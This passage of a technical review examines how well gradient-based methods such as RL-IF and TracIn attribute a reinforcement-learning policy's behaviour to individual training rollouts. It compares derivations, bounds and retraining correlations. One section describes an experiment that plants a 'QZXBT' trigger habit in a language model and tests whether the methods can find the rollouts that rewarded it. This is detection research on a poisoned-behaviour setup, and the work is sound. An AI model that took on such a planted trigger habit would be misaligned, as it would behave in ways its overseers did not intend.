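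Suppose 50 rounds remain, only the difference between the learners changes from round to round, and the engineer wants the omitted rounds to account for at most a tenth of the whole bound. If each update shrinks differences between the learners by 10%, $L$ must be 22. If updates preserve differences, it must be 45, and if they enlarge them by 10%, it must be 49. But at $L=22$, the effective share in the example above is below 0.4%. $L=4$ would be enough only if each update shrank differences by about 44%. The bound describes the worst case, so a smaller $L$ might work in practice, but the engineer couldn't tell from the bound.

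Rege interprets Hu and colleagues' local scores as approximations to a target with a small $L$ and an outcome measured at a nearby checkpoint. Following an episode over more rounds of saved rollouts does not increase $L$, because the altered policy still does not affect what those rollouts contain.

Truncation is least suitable for first discoveries. In the earlier example of a rare behaviour whose probability halves every round, deleting the first success leaves a 36% chance that the behaviour never returns, so the total effect is −0.36. Under truncation, the altered learner trains on the baseline learner's rollouts after $L$ rounds and can pick up the behaviour from them, as in a replay. If enough rounds remain for this to happen, the depth-$L$ target gives an effect of zero.

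## First-order estimates and how they compare with retraining

Importance weights become useless in a long run because they multiply one ratio for every token. An estimate based on derivatives avoids this product by measuring how fast the outcome changes as an episode's weight falls slightly, then extrapolating to full deletion. Liu and colleagues built RL-IF this way. It uses the original run's saved parameters and rollouts to estimate RL-LOO, the effect of removing one use of one record.

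### Following a small shift through later updates

Suppose each round has $M$ gradient steps, and each step averages the gradient of a loss over $b$ records and uses a learning rate $\eta$. Write $v(x)$ for the gradient of record $x$'s loss at the parameters just before the step. Removing record $z^*$ from one step of round $k$ takes away its share of that step, which shifts the parameters by

$$\Delta=\frac{\eta}{b}\,v(z^*).$$

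The rest of the calculation follows this shift to the end of training. Suppose two learners differ by a small $\Delta$ and take a gradient step on the same minibatch. Their gradients differ by about $H\Delta$, where $H$ is the average Hessian of the loss on that minibatch. After the step they differ by $A\Delta$, with

$$A=I-\eta H.$$

This is the optimization effect. It is the only effect for the rest of round $k$, because both learners are still training on the same batch.

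From round $k+1$ on, the two learners also collect different rollouts. A single sampled rollout doesn't change smoothly with the policy, but an average over rollouts does, because their probabilities change smoothly. If $P_\beta$ is the distribution of records $x$ collected by a policy with parameters $\beta$, then for any function $g$ that does not itself depend on $\beta$,

$$\nabla_\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_\beta}[g(x)]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_\beta}\big[g(x)\,\nabla_\beta\log P_\beta(x)^\top\big].$$

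This is the score-function identity, which also underlies the policy gradient. Liu and colleagues take $g(x)$ to be the loss gradient $v(x)$, so the identity gives the change in the average update when the collecting policy changes. Write $q(x)$ for the gradient of the log-probability that the round's policy collects $x$. The estimate from the minibatch is then

$$B=-\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{x}v(x)\,q(x)^\top.$$

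This matrix multiplies $\Delta_{\text{start}}$, the shift at the start of the round, since that policy collected the rollouts. In later rounds, each gradient step therefore changes the shift according to

$$\Delta_{\text{after}}=A\,\Delta_{\text{before}}+B\,\Delta_{\text{start}}.$$

The estimated effect on the outcome measure $f$ is the dot product of the shift after the last step and the gradient of $f$ at the final policy.

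### Scoring every record in one backward pass

The shift has one entry for every parameter of the model, so following a separate shift for each record would take far too long. RL-IF runs the calculation backwards instead, with one vector $u$ that serves all records:

1. Set $u$ to the gradient of $f$ at the final policy.
2. Move back through the gradient steps. At each step, score every record in the minibatch as $\frac{\eta}{b}\,u^\top v(x)$.
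3. Add $B^\top u$ to a running total for the round, then replace $u$ with $A^\top u$.
4. At the start of the round, add the running total to $u$, reset the total to zero and continue with the previous round.

The computer never has to build the matrices, because it can multiply a vector by a Hessian directly and each record's part of $B$ is a product of two vectors. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, scoring one round without the sampling term took 15.9 seconds, compared with 17.7 seconds for training on it. The method needs the parameters from every gradient step, which take a lot of storage for a large model.

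First-order scores are additive, so an engineer can estimate the effect of removing a whole episode by summing the scores of all its records over all their uses. In GRPO, this corresponds to masking an answer while leaving the other answers' advantages unchanged. Dropping the answer would also change those advantages, so an estimate of that effect has to start from the full change in the batch gradient.

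### Dot products and the fixed-buffer version

Hu and colleagues adapted their local scores from TracIn, which takes the dot product of a record's gradient and the outcome measure's gradient. RL-IF reduces to such a dot product if every $A$ is the identity matrix and every $B$ is zero. TracIn therefore does not account for whether later updates shrink, enlarge or redirect the shift.

The group's workshop paper, *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning*, was an intermediate step between TracIn and RL-IF. Its method followed a record's effect through later updates but held the later rollouts fixed, and the paper reported a strong correlation with retraining that also held them fixed. Rege classifies the method as non-local in time but still based on replay. It estimates the fixed-data effect, for which the optimization matrices are sufficient.

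Liu and colleagues repeated this kind of test with RL-IF over horizons of one to five rounds, keeping the rollouts fixed. RL-IF's scores correlated highly with the results of retraining, and the correlation declined slowly as the horizon grew. TracIn did well only at one round. RL-IF's results support the optimization part of the recursion, but the test could not measure any effect of fresh rollouts.

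### What the sampling term captures in the bandit

In the two-round bandit where the fixed-data effect had the wrong sign, removing the first update shifts the learner's log-odds by $-\ln 3$, or −1.10. If the second pull pays, the optimization factor is −0.5 and the sampling factor is +1.5, which add up to 1. If it does not pay, the factors are 1 and 0. Multiplying the shift by these factors and by the slope of the final probability gives these averages over baseline runs:

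| Calculation | Estimated effect of deleting the first update |
|---|---|
| RL-IF without the sampling term | +0.017 |
| RL-IF with the sampling term | −0.055 |
| Exact slope, extrapolated to deletion | −0.225 |
| Total effect | −0.223 |

The sampling term corrects the sign but recovers only a quarter of the effect, because it tracks the change in the *average* update. The altered learner stays 1.10 behind in log-odds on average, but a rewarded pull sends the baseline learner to a final probability of about 0.95 or 0.05, where a small shift in log-odds barely changes it. Deletion matters mainly because it changes how often the learner ends up at each extreme.

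This error should be smaller when a round contains hundreds of episodes, since the update from a large batch is usually closer to its average. It could still be serious when a rare success appears once in a batch or not at all, or when the results of training runs fall into two clusters.

Research on meta-gradients offers an estimator without this flaw. A meta-gradient is the derivative of a learner's later performance with respect to a training setting, such as the learning rate or an episode's weight. In *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022) study a sampling correction that multiplies the score by the later outcome rather than by the next update. In the bandit, this correction averages −0.242, which equals the data-shift term extrapolated from its slope, but a single run would give −0.52, +0.03 or +0.27.

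The noise also grows with batch size, because the correction includes the log-probability of every episode in the batch. Vuorio and colleagues note that most meta-gradient algorithms omit the correction. In their experiments, including it led to better settings but increased the variance. Someone tuning a learning rate can reduce that variance by averaging over many training runs, but an engineer investigating one suspect episode has only one log to work from.

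### Tests with fresh rollouts

Liu and colleagues used the *linear data modeling score* on their robot tasks because the effects of single deletions were too small relative to the noise. The experimenter retrains many times, each time without a random subset of the data. The predicted effect of removing a subset is the sum of its records' scores. The linear data modeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects, so 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation.

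They ran this test on Ant and HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, over two consecutive rounds. For each of three seeds, they removed 100 random subsets of 4,096 samples and retrained 32 times without each, using the altered policy to collect new rollouts later in training, for a total of 9,600 retraining runs per task. On FrozenLake, they measured the effects of single deletions over two rounds with 256 retraining runs. The table gives mean correlations with standard errors, using rank correlations for the robot tasks and ordinary (Pearson) correlations for FrozenLake.

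| Task | RL-IF with sampling term | RL-IF without it | TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.192 ± 0.033 | 0.191 ± 0.037 | 0.055 ± 0.102 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.218 ± 0.026 | 0.218 ± 0.027 | 0.138 ± 0.037 |
| FrozenLake | 0.687 ± 0.041 | 0.461 ± 0.161 | 0.538 ± 0.165 |

RL-IF clearly has some predictive power on the robot tasks, where its rank correlation was about 0.2, compared with −0.031 and −0.063 for random scores. But a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4–5% of the variance in the ranks, so an engineer could not rely on RL-IF to pick out the most harmful subset, let alone the most harmful episode. RL-IF's advantage over TracIn on Ant is also uncertain, because TracIn's standard error is 0.102.

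Noise in the retraining results may account for part of the low correlation. If random differences between runs made up three quarters of the variance in the measured effects, even a perfect estimator would reach a correlation of only about 0.5. To estimate the highest possible correlation, one could retrain without each subset in two separate batches of runs and correlate the two sets of results. Without this estimate, it is hard to say how much of the error comes from RL-IF.

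Each subset contains 4,096 samples, and one round on these tasks contains 4,096 time steps. If a "sample" is a time step, the subsets could not have been different random selections from the first round alone. They may have come from both rounds, or a "sample" may mean one of the 20 uses of each step. If they came from both rounds, it is unclear what removing second-round records means, because the altered policy collects a new second round.

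### Is the sampling effect really small?

Liu and colleagues conclude that the optimization term is often sufficient. The Ant and HalfCheetah results support running RL-IF without the sampling term, because adding it barely changed the scores. The results are weaker evidence that fresh rollouts matter little, because with only two rounds the altered policy has one chance to collect different data. A language model's training run may offer hundreds, and by the small-step bound, the gap between the total and fixed-data effects can grow much faster than the number of rounds.

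The sampling term is also incomplete. A record consists of a state and an action, but Liu and colleagues replace the gradient of the record's full log-probability with $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$. This accounts for the policy's influence on the action it takes in a given state, but not on which states it reaches. For example, if the altered Ant policy stumbles early in an episode, every later position may change. Single-turn language tasks can avoid this omission because the prompt usually does not depend on the policy and the trainer can treat the whole answer as one action.

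PPO introduces a further complication, because the collecting policy also appears in the denominator of its probability ratio. The derivation of $B$ accounts for the change in which records the policy collects, but not for the change in this denominator. For a fixed state with fixed advantages $\hat A(a)$, the average unclipped objective is

$$\sum_a \pi_\beta(a)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_\beta(a)}\,\hat A(a)=\sum_a\pi_\theta(a)\,\hat A(a).$$

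The collecting policy $\pi_\beta$ cancels, so the average update does not depend on which policy chose the actions. However, the sampling term $B$ is generally not zero. For example, suppose two arms always pay 1, the learner chooses each with probability 1/2, and the reward is used as the advantage. An existing difference in log-odds should stay the same on average after one step. The optimization matrix alone gives the correct factor of 1, but adding $B$ gives $1+\eta/4$.

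In PPO without clipping, which these tests used, the real sampling effect must therefore come from other changes. The altered policy may reach different states or receive different advantage estimates. The KL penalty also changes, because it pulls each update towards the policy that collected the batch. The practical version of $B$ does not properly capture these changes, so its small size on Ant and HalfCheetah does not show that the changes are small.

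A more direct test would retrain twice without each subset, once with fresh later rollouts and once with the saved ones. The average difference between the two results would measure the contribution of fresh data without relying on $B$.

On FrozenLake, the sampling term raised the correlation from 0.461 to 0.687, which seems to suggest the opposite. But this difference of 0.226 could be due to chance, since its standard error would be about 0.17 if the two errors were independent. Comparing the two versions seed by seed would give a better idea of whether it is. The settings listed for FrozenLake also have no KL penalty, so the cancellation above applies directly to its policy loss, and it is unclear why the sampling term would help there, if it does.

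### What the bounds assume

Liu and colleagues also prove a bound on the difference that the sampling term can make. Over $H$ later rounds, including it changes the combined matrix that carries the shift forward by at most

$$e^{\alpha}H^{\alpha}-1,\qquad \alpha=\frac{G\sqrt{L}\,\eta_0}{(1-\eta_0\Lambda)^2},$$

relative to the product of the norms of each round's optimization matrix. $G$ limits the size of the loss gradients, $L$ limits the average squared size of the score $\nabla\log P$, and $\Lambda$ limits the curvature, meaning the size of the Hessian.

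The bound grows roughly with the logarithm of $H$ only when $\alpha$ is small. After 100 rounds, it is 6% of the optimization product for $\alpha=0.01$ and 75% for $\alpha=0.1$. For $\alpha=1$, it is 271 times the product, which is too large to be useful. The theorem also assumes that the learning rate falls to a half, a third and a quarter of its initial value over the rounds after the deletion, but the paper lists a single learning rate for each task in its experiments.

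The theorem requires $\eta_0\Lambda<1$, where $\eta_0$ is the learning rate in the first later round multiplied by the number of gradient steps. On Ant, the measured curvature is 2,400, the learning rate is 0.0001 and each round has at least 20 steps, so $\eta_0\Lambda$ is at least 4.8. The bound therefore doesn't apply to Ant, one of the two tasks where the sampling term made no difference.

Measurements of curvature offer a possible explanation for the difference between tasks. Liu and colleagues computed $\eta\sqrt{L}/\Lambda$ as a rough indicator of how much the sampling term matters:

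| Task | Curvature $\Lambda$ | $\sqrt{L}$ | Learning rate $\eta$ | $\eta\sqrt{L}/\Lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 1.3 | 2.4 | 0.005 | 0.0092 |
| HalfCheetah | 65 | 12.0 | 0.0001 | 0.000018 |
| Ant | 2,400 | 12.2 | 0.0001 | 0.0000005 |

The ranking agrees with the correlations, since FrozenLake has by far the largest ratio and is the only task where the term seemed to help. But most of the difference comes from dividing by curvature, which is not part of the theorem's $\alpha$. Without that division, FrozenLake's value is only about ten times Ant's. Three tasks are too few to show that the indicator is reliable, and Liu and colleagues leave open when the sampling effect would dominate.

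Another theorem bounds the error of the whole first-order estimate. If the learning rate is small enough for the number of rounds, the distance between the true and estimated parameter shifts is at most a constant divided by $M^2b^2$. The bound on the shift itself is proportional to $1/(Mb)$, so doubling the minibatch size halves the bound on the shift and quarters the bound on the error. This makes the approximation plausible for one record among many.

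But the proof replaces each later update with its average and ignores minibatch noise. In the bandit, the same simplification caused RL-IF to miss three quarters of the effect. The theorem does not rule out a similar error when it depends on chance whether a later batch contains a rare success.

### Errors from the optimizer and the learning rate

The mismatch between SGD-based scores and Adam training affects Ant and HalfCheetah but not FrozenLake, which Liu and colleagues trained with SGD. This may partly explain FrozenLake's higher correlations. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* shows how large the resulting error can be in supervised tests. It compares the AdamW version with SGD-influence, which tracks the effect of removing an example through later updates, using the same optimization matrices as RL-IF. All the tests used models trained with AdamW and measured the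 true effects by retraining.

| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD version | AdamW version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 on WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 on WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B on Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B on Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Matching the estimate to the optimizer roughly doubled the rank correlations between estimated and actual effects for Llama and GPT-2. But the AdamW version was much less accurate at the higher learning rate on Llama, because a linear approximation gets worse as the steps get larger. Its errors also accumulate as more steps follow the removed example. These models learned from fixed data, so resampling can't explain the low correlations. An AdamW version of RL-IF might therefore improve the Ant and HalfCheetah results more than a better sampling term would.

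### Gradient scores in language models

When Liu and colleagues applied RL-IF to a language model, they used it only as a filter and did not compare its scores with retraining. Nautiyal used the planted "QZXBT" habit to test whether simpler gradient methods, including TracIn, could find the early rollouts that had earned the bonus. This is easier to check than a total effect because the experimenter knows which rollouts earned the bonus.

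The methods found the bonus rollouts more often than chance, but only about as well as ranking by gradient size, which uses no information about the habit. Each method ranked all the rollouts, and Nautiyal took as many from the top as there were bonus rollouts. Between 38% and 42% of these were correct, compared with 39–42% for gradient size and about 9% for chance. Because the bonus made rewards differ within groups, large gradients marked the steps in which the policy had learned something, not the rollouts that produced the habit. All rollouts in a step also shared one stored gradient, so no method could separate them.

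Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each of a set of newly sampled answers, and measured how often a method ranked an answer with the planted word above one without it in the same group, after adjusting for fluency. Chance is 0.5. Ranking by the gradient's direction scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 on three seeds, and ranking by its size scored 0.73, 0.52 and 0.74. Each method was near chance on one seed and above it on the other two, so a single run could have suggested either that the method worked or that it didn't. When Nautiyal sampled new answers from the second model, the score for direction fell from 0.62 to 0.53.

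These experiments did not test RL-IF, and a record can contain the planted word without having a large total effect. But RL-IF's initial shift is proportional to the record's gradient, so its scores could suffer from the same confusion. A test on language models should check whether RL-IF beats gradient size alone, on several seeds and with fresh rollouts after each deletion. One result gives some hope for finer-grained methods: on all three seeds, the gradient of the trigger word's own tokens aligned with a target built from real responses, although the signal disappeared in the gradient of the whole answer.

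### Why better training does not validate the estimate

Liu and colleagues call their filtering method RINSE. Across six standard tasks, it needed 42.8% fewer rollouts on average than ordinary PPO to reach the same performance. Because of the extra computation, it did not always save time, and on FrozenLake it took 16% longer.

RINSE uses RL-IF without the sampling term and retrains on saved rollouts, so its success is only weak evidence about the total effect. Its success also doesn't confirm that the individual scores are correct. On HalfCheetah, the highest discard ratios led to worse final results than no filtering. If every negative score correctly identified a record that harmed training, and the effects were additive, removing more of these records should have helped.

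Other filters improve training even though their scores are further from measuring an episode's effect on the final policy. In *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) discard language-model episodes whose gradients point away from those of human-preferred solutions and give more weight to the episodes that align best. Across five models and three reasoning benchmarks, this raised the share of exactly correct answers by 3 to 13 percentage points over ordinary PPO. The scores are dot products at the current policy, so they do not account for later updates or rollouts.

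*Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* uses no outcome measure. Its method, DTV, compares each rollout's gradient with the average gradient of its minibatch and discards rollouts whose gradients point the opposite way. This improved training with both PPO and GRPO. Discarding a gradient that conflicts with the rest of the batch can make the next update less noisy, regardless of how the rollout would have affected the final policy.
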